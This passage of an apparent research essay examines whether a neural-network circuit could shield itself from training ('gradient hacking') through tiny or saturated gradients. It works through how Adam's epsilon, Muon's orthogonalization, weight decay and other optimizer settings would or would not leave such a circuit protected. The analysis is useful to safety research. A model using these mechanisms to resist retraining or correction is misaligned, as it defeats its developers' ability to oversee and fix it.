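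The difference matters under Adam because even a rare gradient can move weights a long way. A latent that fires on one token in 100 million would receive a gradient about once every 760 steps at that batch size, and each gradient could move its weights by up to 32 times the learning rate with the default settings. This doesn't necessarily revive the latent. Simon and colleagues describe earlier findings that when a feature activates briefly after a long silence, the resulting Adam update can be large enough to deactivate it permanently. But the weights still change, so a protected circuit would have to stay inactive on every training example.

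## Controlled experiments: does Adam train parameters whose gradients are small?

Optimization researchers have studied parameters with small gradients for reasons unrelated to gradient hacking, mostly to find out why Adam trains language models so much better than SGD. Their best-documented case is rare words.

### Rare words

Kunstner, Milligan and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, trained GPT2-Small, a 12-layer language model, on the text collection WikiText-103 with SGD and with Adam. They sorted the vocabulary's 50,608 tokens (words or parts of words) by frequency, divided them into groups that each made up about 10% of the text, and tracked the loss on each group for about 15,000 steps. Both optimizers used momentum and a constant learning rate chosen by grid search. Adam lowered the loss on every group,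 while SGD lowered it on the most frequent tokens but made little or no progress on the rarest. The same difference appeared in the validation loss, so Adam had not just memorised the rare tokens.

Rare tokens receive small gradients because of how the last layer works. It has one row of weights for each token. To score a token, the network multiplies that row by h, its internal representation of the text so far, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token k comes next and the model gave it probability p, the gradient for row k is −(1 − p)·h. If another token comes next, it is p·h. Once the model has learned not to expect k in the wrong places, the second kind nearly vanishes, and the average gradient is about

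−π·(1 − p)·h̄

Here π is the frequency of token k, and h̄ is the average representation of the text before it. If the model predicts two tokens equally well and one is a thousand times rarer, the rarer token's gradient is therefore about a thousand times smaller.

A higher learning rate does not solve this for SGD. Kunstner and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one weight w per token and a loss of π·w²/2 for each, where π is the token's frequency. In natural text, the frequency of the k-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/k. At the highest learning rate they consider safe for the most common token, each SGD step multiplies the k-th token's weight by 1 − 1/k. Halving the weight takes about 690 steps for the 1,000th token and 6,900 for the 10,000th. Sign descent moves all the weights at the same speed.

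They also prove a version of this for a simple classification problem in which all examples of a class are identical and different classes share no features. With infinitely small steps, the loss on a class under gradient descent falls in proportion to 1/(π·t), where t is the training time. Under sign descent, it falls exponentially, at a rate that does not depend on π.

In the GPT2-Small experiment, ε would not have changed this much. Each batch contained 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 524,288 tokens. If a token occurs once in a batch and an entry of h equals 1, the corresponding weight gets a gradient of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ from that occurrence, which is about 190 times the default ε.

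### Is the rarity itself responsible?

The result on GPT2-Small doesn't prove that rarity causes the difference between the optimizers, because language models differ from image classifiers in many other ways. Kunstner and colleagues therefore created the same imbalance in image data. They took the ten classes of handwritten digits in MNIST, with about 5,000 images each, and added 10,240 new classes with five images each by drawing a small barcode in the corner of existing images. Every training step used the whole dataset. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the half of the images in the rare classes, while Adam learned both halves.

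When the network trained only on the barcoded images, where all classes are equally common, both optimizers reached negligible error within 200 steps. This shows that the barcodes themselves were not hard to learn. Gradient descent also learned the imbalanced data after a much longer run, so it was slow on the rare classes rather than stuck in a local minimum. Under SGD, protection by tiny gradients would also work by slowing learning.

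To isolate the part of Adam that matters, Kunstner and colleagues trained only the last layer of a one-layer transformer on a small text dataset, freezing the rest and again using all the data at every step. They compared gradient descent, Adam, sign descent and normalised gradient descent, which divides the whole gradient by its length. Sign descent behaved much like Adam. Normalisation helped, but it did less to close the gap between frequent and rare tokens, because it multiplies every parameter's gradient by the same number, and the rows for rare tokens needed their own rescaling.

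Rarity does not slow gradient descent if the representations of all examples are orthogonal, because gradient descent then learns each example independently. Kunstner and colleagues consider such data unlikely in practice, since examples of the same class usually have similar representations. They do not claim that class imbalance is the only reason for Adam's advantage.

### How close a rare word comes to a protected circuit

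The row of a rare token is much like a circuit that tiny gradients are supposed to protect. Its average gradient is small but nonzero, well above ε, and fairly steady in direction. Over the same number of steps, SGD barely changes what the row does, while Adam changes it noticeably. So all five premises of the Adam argument, and its conclusion, hold in a real network in these experiments.

But a rare token's average gradient is small because the token is missing from most positions. When it does appear, its row receives a gradient of ordinary size, whereas the gradient in a saturated unit can be tiny on every example. Kunstner and colleagues also found that giving rare classes more weight in the loss can improve SGD. Developers can do this because they know which tokens are rare, but they would not know which examples to upweight for a hidden circuit.

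Training the rare rows can also reduce the loss much more than training a protected circuit. Each row has a small gradient, but together the rare tokens make up a large share of the text, and the model predicts them badly. The loss might hardly depend on a protected circuit, so its gradients could be mostly noise.

Some evidence also suggests that Adam's separate rescaling matters most in the last layer. Kunstner and colleagues cite a study that recovered Adam's performance while training most of a language model with SGD and using Adam only for the last layer and the normalisation parameters. This suggests that, in ordinary language models, SGD does not leave many important parameters in the middle layers untrained. A circuit in those layers that relied on tiny gradients for protection would be unusual, and the rare-word result is weaker evidence about it.

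### The effect of batch size

Two later studies qualify the rare-word explanation. In *Is your batch size the problem*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) tuned SGD and Adam thoroughly on transformer language models and found that SGD with momentum can perform about as well as Adam when batches are small. They note that the imbalance between common and rare words does not easily explain this result, because small batches contain rare words in the same proportion as large ones.

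*Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) reports that Adam keeps its advantage over SGD on HG38, a human DNA dataset with a small vocabulary whose tokens occur about equally often, so the gap does not require rare tokens. For a fixed amount of training data, the advantage shifts from SGD to Adam as batch size grows. A simple theoretical model in the paper predicts that this crossover depends on the noise and the distribution of curvature, and that in some cases one optimizer does better at every batch size. All the experiments clip the length of the whole gradient, so the SGD they test is not quite plain SGD.

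Neither study contradicts the finding that Adam trains rare rows faster per step at large batch sizes, but they affect what it implies about SGD. If SGD matches Adam's overall loss on small batches, it has probably learned the rare words too, since failing on them would raise the average loss considerably. With a fixed amount of data, smaller batches allow more steps, which helps SGD. Small gradients therefore protected the rare rows partly because training ran for too few steps. SGD would still need far more steps than any developer could pay to run to train parameters whose gradients are a million times smaller than the others.

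### Sign descent with large and small batches

If the size of a gradient mattered for good training, an optimizer that used only its sign should do badly. Kunstner and colleagues tested this in their earlier study, which found that Adam keeps its lead with almost no batch noise. They used two image classification tasks, two language modelling tasks and one question answering task, tuned the learning rate separately for every batch size, and repeated each run with three random seeds.

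With small batches, sign descent could do worse than plain SGD, but it improved more than any other method as batches grew. With the whole dataset in each batch, it came close to Adam on the language tasks and beat it on some problems. Normalised gradient descent did better than sign descent with small batches, but it stopped improving sooner as batches grew and did worse with full batches. Plain SGD hardly improved per step with larger batches, so noise did not explain its poor performance on these tasks.

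This pattern agrees with the theory of noisy gradients, in which Adam takes shorter steps when a gradient's sign is unreliable and sign descent does not. The experiments support the claims that Adam moves a circuit with small gradients quickly when noise is small relative to those gradients, and that more noise slows the movement.

The full-batch runs took far fewer steps than the others, and Kunstner and colleagues acknowledge that these runs may cover only the beginning of training. They also kept the learning rate constant, so a schedule might have helped SGD. On the image task CIFAR-10, SGD improved with batch size as much as Adam did, so the result may not apply to every architecture.

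*In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* tests the same idea on normal language-model training. Orvieto and Gower trained well over a thousand language models to compare Adam with simpler optimizers after careful tuning. One of these, signed momentum, averages recent gradients and then uses only the sign of the average. It closed 96% of the gap between SGD and Adam, but the remaining 4% still amounted to a slowdown of about 25%.

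Most of Adam's benefit therefore remains when the optimizer discards the size of the averaged gradient. Adam's shorter steps for noisy gradients would account for the rest. Developers are unlikely to give up this insensitivity to gradient size, which threatens a protected circuit, because it also makes Adam useful.

### Varying ε

Orvieto and Gower trained models with different values of ε, which tests how small a gradient can be and still matter. The models did about equally well at every ε from 10⁻⁶ down to 10⁻¹⁵, but worse at 10⁻³.

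With ε = 10⁻³, Adam treats gradients well below 10⁻³ much as SGD would. The drop in performance suggests that many useful parameters have gradients in that range and need Adam's rescaling. Lowering ε from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁵ extended the rescaling to smaller gradients but made no visible difference, so either few parameters had gradients below 10⁻⁶ or those parameters contributed little to predicting text.

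A protected circuit could easily belong to that last group. If its gradients were a steady 10⁻⁹, it would move at 0.1% of full speed with ε = 10⁻⁶ and at full speed with ε = 10⁻¹⁵. This difference might not affect the perplexity. The test is good evidence that Adam's rescaling matters for gradients of roughly 10⁻⁴, but it doesn't settle whether the rescaling matters for gradients near the default ε.

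### Loss spikes after gradients fade

In the experiments so far, the small gradients persisted. Other researchers have studied what Adam does after gradients have almost disappeared, usually to explain sudden jumps in the training loss. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple quadratic loss, θ²/2, on which gradient descent converges at any learning rate below 2. Adam, with β2 = 0.99, first approached the minimum and then jumped away from it, even at a learning rate of 0.001.

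The cause is the second moment. Near the minimum, the gradient became much smaller than √v, in one run about 10⁻¹⁵ compared with 0.1. So v fell by a factor of β2 at every step, and the multiplier α/√v grew. Adam becomes unstable when this multiplier, times the curvature, exceeds

2·(1 + β1)/(1 − β1)

which is 38 for β1 = 0.9. The curvature of this loss is 1, and the spikes began when α/√v reached about 38 at every learning rate tested. After that, each step overshot the minimum by more than the last, until the gradients were large enough to raise v again. With β2 = 0.9, v followed the gradients more closely and the loss rose only slightly.

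Bai and colleagues found the same sequence of events in small networks and in a transformer with about 10 million parameters, trained on 900,000 artificial sequences. The transformer's loss spiked seven times. Before each spike, v for the embeddings and for some of the attention weights was multiplied by 0.999003 per step, almost exactly the 0.999 (β2) expected with no gradient. In a two-layer network, raising ε to 0.1 as a spike began stopped it, because a larger ε limits the multiplier.

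These spikes can move a parameter out of a region of small gradients without a steady gradient, even when the parameter is already at a minimum. A spike could therefore dislodge a circuit that kept its gradients small by staying at a well-fitted minimum. But the jump does not push the circuit towards what the developers want, and in the quadratic example the parameter returned to the minimum. Bai and colleagues classify the spikes in their transformers as neutral, beneficial, malignant or catastrophic.

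The mechanism also requires curvature, which a truly flat region lacks. With a learning rate of 0.001 and the default ε, the multiplier cannot exceed 100,000, so a direction with curvature below about 0.0004 stays stable however small v becomes. For a single sigmoid with an upstream gradient of 1, the curvature at z = 10 has a magnitude of about 0.000045. This mechanism would therefore not move the unit out of saturation, which would take a steady gradient.

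### The slingshot effect

A related phenomenon occurs in classifiers that already fit their training data perfectly. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer with about 450,000 parameters to do division modulo a prime number. It reached high training accuracy after around 300 steps. Long after that, training settled into a cycle in which the last layer's weights grew quickly, the loss spiked, and the weights then stayed at a constant size for a while before growing again.

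The earlier layers are more relevant to protection. Their outputs barely changed while the last layer grew, then changed rapidly around the spike. Accuracy on held-out problems tended to jump at the same time, after more than 100,000 steps without improvement. So the network's internal representations changed in a way that affected its behaviour, even though it had almost no loss left to reduce.

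Thilak and colleagues saw these cycles with Adam, AdamW and RMSprop, but not with SGD (with or without momentum) or Adagrad. Adagrad also rescales each parameter's update separately, but it divides by the root of the sum of all past squared gradients, so its multiplier can never grow. Smaller values of ε produced more cycles. With ε = 10⁻⁵, there were none, and the model had not generalised to held-out problems after 500,000 steps.

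They suspected high curvature in the loss. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching*, trace the cycles to rounding instead. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the correct answer's score exceeds all the others by about 16, the gradient for that score rounds to exactly zero. The gradients for the wrong answers remain tiny but nonzero, so the gradients for all the scores no longer sum to zero, as they would in exact arithmetic. The last layer's weights then drift in a common direction, the features feeding that layer drift the opposite way, and each drift speeds up the other.

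Eventually the drift shrinks the lead of the correct answer on some examples, and their missing gradient returns. Liu and colleagues estimate that a typical gradient is about 3 × 10⁻⁹ before the spike, below ε, and that the returning gradient is at least 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, above ε. With a learning rate of 0.001, the measured updates in the last layer rose from about 0.00001 to 0.0004, which is less than half a full-size step. The loss nevertheless rose to the level of random guessing, because many weights took such steps at once.

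Several interventions support this explanation. Computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removed the spikes, and so did restoring the balance between the gradients by hand. When the training loss reached exactly zero, Liu and colleagues replaced Adam with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 100,000, which is Adam's learning rate divided by ε. The spike came at about the same time as under Adam, as the formula for gradients far below ε predicts, though gradient descent did not recover from it.

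The result also shows that a gradient rounded to exactly zero can become nonzero again during training. Other gradients remained, and Adam's large multiplier let them move the weights until the first gradient no longer rounded to zero. This resembles the dead latents that revived when a shared bias moved, except that here the remaining gradients were themselves tiny.

Most of these runs used the whole dataset at every step and no weight decay, and the cycles are much less likely in ordinary training. When Liu and colleagues trained an image classifier with batches of 256, about half the examples had exactly zero loss after a million steps, but no spike occurred. The other examples still produced gradients, which kept v from collapsing. A language model with 110 million parameters also had exactly zero loss on about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each step, mostly in predictable phrases such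 as "example.org". Because these zeros were tied to particular tokens rather than weights, they did not by themselves protect any weights.

### When the objective changes

In reinforcement learning, larger gradients often follow a period of small ones because the objective changes during training. For example, an agent may learn to predict targets that come from an older copy of itself, and each replacement of that copy creates a new learning problem. In *Adam on Local Time*, Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024) found that gradients grow considerably after such changes. Adam's steps can then exceed the learning rate, as they do when a gradient follows a long period of near-zero gradients.

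Adam-Rel, a variant of Adam, keeps m and v but resets the step counter t to zero whenever the objective changes. Bias correction then works as it does at the start of training, which prevents steps from growing much beyond full size. On ten Atari games, agents trained with the DQN algorithm reached 65.7% of human performance with Adam-Rel and 28.8% with Adam. Resetting m and v as well gave only 23.5%, so keeping some memory of past gradients helped.

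The improvement in scores is indirect evidence that Adam's oversized steps do harm, because Adam-Rel changes the step size in other ways too. If the gradient stays the same across a reset, the formula from Ellis and colleagues gives a first step of 32% of full size, falling to about 15% after about 13 steps. With resets every 16 steps, as in some common setups, a parameter with steady gradients would never take a step larger than a third of full size. But this reduction applies to large and small gradients alike. When a circuit that has had small gradients suddenly receives a much larger one, Adam-Rel removes the overshoot but still takes a step of about full size.

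### No resistance to training

None of the networks in these experiments had a mechanism to resist training. The rare rows moved because changing them consistently in one direction improved the model's predictions of rare words. A circuit that resisted training might receive gradients that conflict between batches or push it further into saturation. Optimization researchers had no reason to build such a circuit, and we can't tell from a faster fall in the loss under Adam how it would respond to training.

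Most of the experiments also measured the loss of a whole model or a group of tokens, not the behaviour of a chosen set of weights. In the rare-word experiments, gradients were both small and infrequent, and in the slingshot runs, small gradients occurred together with rounding. A more direct experiment would take a working circuit in a trained network, saturate it by a known amount, and fine-tune copies of the network with SGD and Adam on data that favours changing the circuit. Repeating this at several values of ε and noise levels would separate the effect of the gradient's size from that of its consistency.

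## Observations from large training runs

In the calculations for a single sigmoid, the gradients stayed well above ε partly because the upstream gradient was 1. Ordinary gradients in large language models are far smaller. Several research groups have found gradients so close to ε that Adam no longer rescaled them properly, and they usually lowered ε in response.

### Gradients shrink as models grow

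In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers of increasing size with AdamW, at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. They tracked the root mean square (RMS) of each layer's gradient, a measure of the typical size of its entries. The RMS fell as the model grew and as the learning rate rose. At the largest size and the highest learning rate, it was about 10⁻⁸, the same as AdamW's default ε.

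In a model with 4.8 billion parameters, trained at a learning rate of 0.3 with ε = 10⁻⁸, the updates became small once the gradients fell to ε. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss and prevented the gradients from collapsing, while raising it to 10⁻⁶ made the loss diverge. Since only ε differed between these runs, they are good evidence that ε can switch off Adam's rescaling in whole layers of a fairly large model.

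The gradients shrink because of the normalization layer just before the output, and this can happen without any unit saturating. The gradients of everything before this layer are inversely proportional to the size of the representation entering it, which can grow with the learning rate and the size of the network.

However, a learning rate of 0.3 is extreme. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports peak learning rates of 0.0003 to 0.0009 for the OLMo 2 language models, which have 7 to 32 billion parameters. The experiment doesn't show that a normal run of that size would reach the threshold.

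Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, derived how fast gradients shrink as a model gets wider under four parameterizations, then trained tens of thousands of models to test the theory. A parameterization is a rule for how the initial weights, fixed multipliers and learning rates should change with width. The models ranged in width from 128 to 16,384 and in size from 9.9 million to 26.8 billion parameters. Over that range, the theory predicts that hidden-layer gradients at the start of training shrink 11-fold under the standard parameterization, 128-fold under NTK and muP, and about 1,450-fold under the mean-field parameterization. For any fixed ε, a wide enough model will therefore cross the threshold.

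### Three remedies, and an Adam without ε

Everett and colleagues compared a baseline ε of 10⁻⁹ with three remedies:

1. A smaller constant, 10⁻¹⁵.
2. A separate ε for each layer, which shrinks with width at the same rate as that layer's gradients are expected to.
3. Adam-atan2, a new version of Adam that has no ε.

All three remedies helped about equally. They improved the loss substantially under the mean-field parameterization and modestly under NTK, with larger gains in larger models. They had no effect under the standard parameterization or muP at the sizes tested. Apart from ε and rounding, the standard and NTK parameterizations are mathematically equivalent with suitable learning rates, and so are muP and mean-field. The members of each pair performed differently with the baseline ε but about the same with a remedy, so ε very likely caused the difference.

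Adam-atan2 replaces the ratio m̂/(√v̂ + ε) with

atan2(m̂, √v̂)

This standard library function gives the angle whose tangent is m̂/√v̂. The angle is almost equal to the ratio when the ratio is small, and it never exceeds π/2 (about 1.57). The function is defined even when both inputs are zero, so it needs no ε. A steady gradient makes m̂ and √v̂ equal in size, so the step is π/4 (about 0.79) times the learning rate, whether the gradient is 0.1 or 10⁻¹⁵.

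Rounding doesn't restore the protection either. In 32-bit arithmetic, the square of a gradient much below 10⁻²⁰ rounds to zero, but the gradient itself does not. Then √v̂ is zero, m̂ is not, and atan2 returns its maximum of 1.57. Under Adam-atan2, shrinking a steady gradient would therefore not protect a circuit unless the gradient became exactly zero.

The remedies worked equally well for whole layers but would affect a protected circuit differently. A separate ε for each layer follows that layer's typical gradient, so a circuit with far smaller gradients than the rest of its layer could still be below the threshold and so remain protected. A very small constant ε largely removes this protection, and Adam-atan2 removes it completely. *FAdam* (2024) proposes setting ε to the smaller of 10⁻⁸ and 1% of the gradient's RMS, which has the same weakness as the per-layer remedy. Gradients 10,000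 times smaller than the RMS would remain below that threshold however large the model.

### What developers report about ε

The OLMo developers lowered ε, which weakens the protection from tiny gradients. An earlier OLMo model used 10⁻⁵, which some popular training programs still use by default. Walsh and colleagues compared this with 10⁻⁸ and found that the lower value allowed larger updates early in training. The loss fell faster, and the size of the gradient settled sooner and stayed lower. *OLMoE* (2024) reports that the same change significantly improved a related model and that training remained stable.

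A rough calculation shows why an ε of 10⁻⁵ was too high. OLMo 2 clips the length of the whole gradient to 1, so the RMS of a gradient with 7 billion entries is at most 1/√(7 billion), or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. Even at that maximum, an ε of 10⁻⁵ would reduce a typical parameter's step to about half of full size.

The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with 560 billion parameters trained with ε = 10⁻¹⁶. The developers chose this value after tests on models with 390,000 to 400 million parameters. The loss rose sharply when ε approached the RMS of the gradients, but once ε was well below that level, lowering it further made almost no difference. The developers attribute the growing importance of ε in large models to smaller initial weights and larger batches. Batch averaging is also why Gao and colleagues had to lower ε for their sparse autoencoders.

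Published values of ε range from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁶. β2 varies less. Wortsman and colleagues used 0.95, as did the two 2026 language-model studies mentioned at the start. At that value, a sudden drop in a circuit's gradient would protect the circuit for only a few hundred steps.

### How small a circuit's gradient would have to be

*On the O(√d/K^¼) Convergence Rate of AdamW Measured by ℓ1 Norm* (2025) estimates that the noise variance per parameter is about 10⁻¹⁰ for GPT-2, which implies gradients of about 10⁻⁵. If a circuit's gradients were steady and 1,000 times smaller than its neighbours', they would be about equal to Adam's default ε of 10⁻⁸, and Adam would take steps about half the normal size.

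The table extends this to other cases. Its entries for the two largest models are based on a whole-gradient length of 1, which is the upper limit for OLMo 2 and only an illustration for a model of LongCat-Flash's size. The last column gives the input z at which a sigmoid's slope would be small enough for half-size steps, if its neighbours are at z = 0 and everything else is equal.

| Case | Typical gradient | ε | Half-size steps if the gradient is smaller by | 1% steps if smaller by | Sigmoid input z for half-size steps |
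|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, default ε | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ | 1,000 | 100,000 | 8.3 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 560 | 56,000 | 7.7 |
| 560 billion parameters, LongCat-Flash's ε | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 13 billion | 1.3 trillion | 24.7 |
| 4.8 billion parameters, learning rate 0.3 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 1 | 100 | 0 |

With the default ε, a circuit in a large model would reach the threshold at about z = 8, well below the 18.4 calculated earlier for an upstream gradient of 1, but this would only halve Adam's speed. With LongCat-Flash's ε, a saturated unit would get almost no protection until its gradient was billions of times smaller than its neighbours'.

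Some parameters in large models already have much smaller gradients than others. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks, or experts. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre et al., 2026) points out that if a model chooses 8 of 256 experts for each token, an expert receives about 3% of the batch. Since the loss averages over all tokens, the expert's average gradient is about 32 times smaller than if every token reached it. Experts often contain more than 90% of such a model's parameters, and AdamW trains them successfully. Like those of rare words, their average gradients are small but still far above ε.

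None of these reports follows a single circuit. The largest entries dominate an RMS, so a layer whose RMS gradient is above ε can still contain many parameters with gradients below it. Training reports rarely give the distribution within a layer. *Replaying the Same Gradients at a Different ε* (2026) sets up a finer test on a small model by recalculating how one rare word's weights move under a different ε. For large models, the evidence supports conclusions about typical parameters, but the figures for a protected circuit are extrapolations.

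### Weight decay below the threshold

A gradient below ε protects a weight from the loss but not from weight decay, which could change the weight more than the remaining gradient does over a long pretraining run. In OLMo 2's training, weight decay multiplies every parameter except the embeddings by 1 − 0.1·α at each step, where α is the current learning rate. The main training stage of the 7-billion-parameter model took about 930,000 steps, and the learning rates over those steps add up to roughly 183. A weight that received no gradient throughout would shrink to about e^−18 of its initial value, or one hundred-millionth.

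Weight decay shrinks a weight of 0.02, a typical initial size in OLMo 2, unless the gradient produces steady opposing steps of at least 0.2% of full size. With ε = 10⁻⁸, this requires a gradient of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

Weight decay can also bring a unit out of saturation. Suppose a sigmoid's input is z = 30, produced entirely by decaying weights with constant inputs. At the model's peak learning rate, the weights halve in about 23,000 steps, or 2.5% of the run. This reduces z to 15 and makes the sigmoid's slope more than three million times larger, so Adam can move the unit again if the upstream gradient has not shrunk.

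This shrinkage would not necessarily destroy a circuit, because its inputs might grow or a later normalization layer might cancel the change in size. Fine-tuning also shrinks weights much less. With the same decay setting, 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ would shrink a weight by only 1%. So a circuit with gradients below the ε threshold might survive fine-tuning quite well, but an unused circuit would be much less likely to survive pretraining.

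### Large models trained with Muon

Developers no longer train all the largest models with AdamW. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used Muon for its V4 series to get faster convergence and more stable training. The series has two models, with 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters, according to the abstract of *DeepSeek-V4*. *MuonAll* (2025) describes an earlier example, Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters trained with Muon on 5.7 trillion tokens.

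Khona and colleagues, at NVIDIA, compared AdamW with Muon and SOAP (a relative of Shampoo) on models with up to 72 billion parameters. Muon and SOAP consistently did better than AdamW, and with batches of up to 100 million tokens, AdamW's results deteriorated while theirs did not. Khona and colleagues still describe Adam-style optimizers as the most common choice for pretraining language models, and both OLMo 2 and LongCat-Flash used them.

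Models trained with Muon also use AdamW for some parameters. A blog post, *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), lists the embeddings, prediction heads and normalization parameters as those trained with AdamW in V4. *MUON+* (2026) uses nearly the same division in its experiments. In such runs, Adam's rescaling would therefore apply to a circuit in the embeddings, and Muon's to a circuit in the attention or feed-forward matrices.

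### How Muon treats a weak direction

Muon works with the singular values of a gradient matrix. Any matrix is a sum of separate directions, each of which links one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs, and a singular value is the strength of one direction. For each weight matrix, Muon does the following:

1. It adds the new gradient to a running average, M.
2. It divides M by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result, X, has no singular value above 1.
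3. It applies the formula below several times, usually five, to bring the singular values close to 1.
4. It multiplies the result by the learning rate and usually a factor for the matrix's shape, and subtracts it from the weights.

The formula is a Newton–Schulz iteration:

X ← a·X + b·(XXᵀ)X + c·(XXᵀ)²X

with a = 3.4445, b = −4.775 and c = 2.0315. It leaves the directions unchanged and replaces each singular value s with

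a·s + b·s³ + c·s⁵

If s is very small, the last two terms are negligible, so each iteration multiplies s by 3.4445 and five iterations multiply it by about 485 (3.4445⁵). A direction with one millionth of the matrix's norm therefore ends at about 0.0005 of full size. Adam, by contrast, would give a steady gradient a full-size step as long as it was above ε.

DeepSeek V4 uses ten iterations, according to *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train*. The first eight use the coefficients above, and the last two use 2, −1.5 and 0.5 to bring the singular values to 1. A very small singular value grows by a factor of 3.4445⁸ × 2², or about 79,000. The table gives the results in exact arithmetic.

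| Singular value after step 2 | After five standard iterations | After DeepSeek V4's ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.048 | 1.00 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0005 | 0.079 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.000005 | 0.0008 |

In a large matrix, even an ordinary direction has only a small share of the norm. If a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns had equally strong directions, each would start at 1/64 of the norm, or about 0.016. A direction 1,000 times weaker would start at 0.000016. Five iterations would bring that weaker direction to less than 1% of full size, but V4's ten would bring it to 89%. The number of iterations largely determines how well a weak direction is protected. Developers often do this calculation in low-precision arithmetic, which adds some uncertainty because rounding errors from strong directions could swamp a very weak one.

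Developers have some incentive to orthogonalize more accurately. Eschenhagen and colleagues compared the usual iteration with an exact calculation of the singular values in a 320-million-parameter language model. At a batch size of 256, the exact version reached a perplexity of 25.68, lower than the iteration's 26.08. An exact calculation would bring every nonzero singular value to 1, however small it was, but it takes more computation.

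Even the exact version would not necessarily enlarge a protected circuit's gradients. Suppose a layer has two units and two inputs, and the second unit's gradients are 1,000 times smaller than the first's. If each unit's gradient involves a different input, the rows of the gradient matrix are (1, 0) and (0, 0.001). These rows point in separate directions, so five iterations raise the second unit's step from 0.1% of the first's to about two thirds. If both gradients involve the same input, the rows are (1, 0) and (0.001, 0). These point in the same direction, so the second unit's step stays at 0.1% of the first's after any number of iterations. Adam would give both units full-size steps in either case, as long as the gradients were steady and well above ε.

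A real circuit would probably be somewhere in between, because its gradients come from a different mix of examples than other units' gradients but involve many of the same inputs. Muon therefore threatens a small-gradient circuit less reliably than Adam does. But Muon keeps no second moment, so it doesn't shorten its steps when a direction is noisy, and old large gradients affect it only until they fade from M.

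SOAP is closer to Adam. It rotates each gradient matrix to remove most of the correlations between rows and between columns, applies Adam to the rotated entries, and rotates the result back. This could change circuits that ordinary Adam leaves protected, such as one that lies along a combination of two weights where the loss is nearly flat, even though each weight's own gradient is large.

### Lion and Adam-mini

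Lion and Adam-mini simplify Adam in ways that have opposite effects on small gradients. Lion, like signed momentum, uses only the sign of an averaged gradient, so it needs no ε and takes a full-size step for any nonzero average. A tiny, inconsistent gradient would therefore disturb a circuit more under Lion than under Adam. Adam-mini saves memory by keeping one second moment for a whole block of weights, such as those that feed one neuron. If a weight's gradient is 1,000 times smaller than is typical for its block, the weight moves about 1,000 times more slowly than its neighbours, much as it would under SGD. This protects a single weight in an otherwise active neuron, but not a saturated neuron whose incoming weights form their own block, because those weights all have small gradients and Adam-mini scales the whole block up.

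## Experiments on models built to resist training

Developers of the large models described so far wanted them to learn quickly, but other researchers have built networks meant to be hard to attack or retrain, and a few tested more than one optimizer. These experiments come closest to testing deliberate protection, although the protection rarely relied on small gradients.

### Saturation in image classifiers

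An early precedent involves gradients with respect to a network's input instead of its parameters. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong, and many methods for finding one follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot et al., 2015) proposed defensive distillation. This method trains a network whose scores are divided by a constant T before the softmax, then trains a second network of the same size on the first one's output probabilities, with the same division. The second network is then used without the division.

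Carlini and Wagner explain in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) why existing attacks failed against this defence. The second network learns to make its scores about T times larger. With T = 100, their measure of the scores' average size rose from 5.8 to 482, so the softmax was deeply saturated once the division by T was removed. If the correct class would normally lead by 10, it now leads by 1,000, and the probability of a wrong class is about e^−1000, or 10^−434. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about 10^−45, so most of the gradients came out as exactly zero.

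Because the gradients were zero, the attack failed both with a method that uses only the gradient's sign and with L-BFGS, an approximate second-order method. Making the gradients nonzero fixed L-BFGS, but the sign method still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

The defence nevertheless added almost no robustness. Carlini and Wagner's own attacks succeeded on every image, and on handwritten digits the average size of the alteration rose only from 1.76 to 2.2. Saturation had shrunk the gradient, but the classifier was still almost as sensitive to its input because the scores before the softmax still varied with the pixels. Anyone who can choose what to differentiate can use those scores to avoid saturation at the output. Saturation inside a network is harder to avoid because later layers may receive only the saturated unit's output.

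### A toy network fitted to its optimizer

Pope built a network whose inactive ReLUs blocked every gradient to the earlier layers, and tested its resistance to retraining mainly with SGD. Pope also used SGD to search for the network's starting weights. Retraining ran for 70 to 120 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, and the loss was the absolute difference between the output and sin(x).

These settings explain why the network started with an output of 1.68. With the last ReLUs closed, the output is just the final bias. While the bias is above 1, it exceeds sin(x) for every x, so the loss has a slope of 1 with respect to it. Each SGD step lowers the bias by 0.01, and 70 steps take it from 1.68 to 0.98, close to the constant 1 that the search was meant to preserve. The final bias was the one parameter the search couldn't block, so the search gave it a starting value that suited a particular learning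 rate and number of steps. At a learning rate of 0.001, either SGD or Adam would have left the output at about 1.61.

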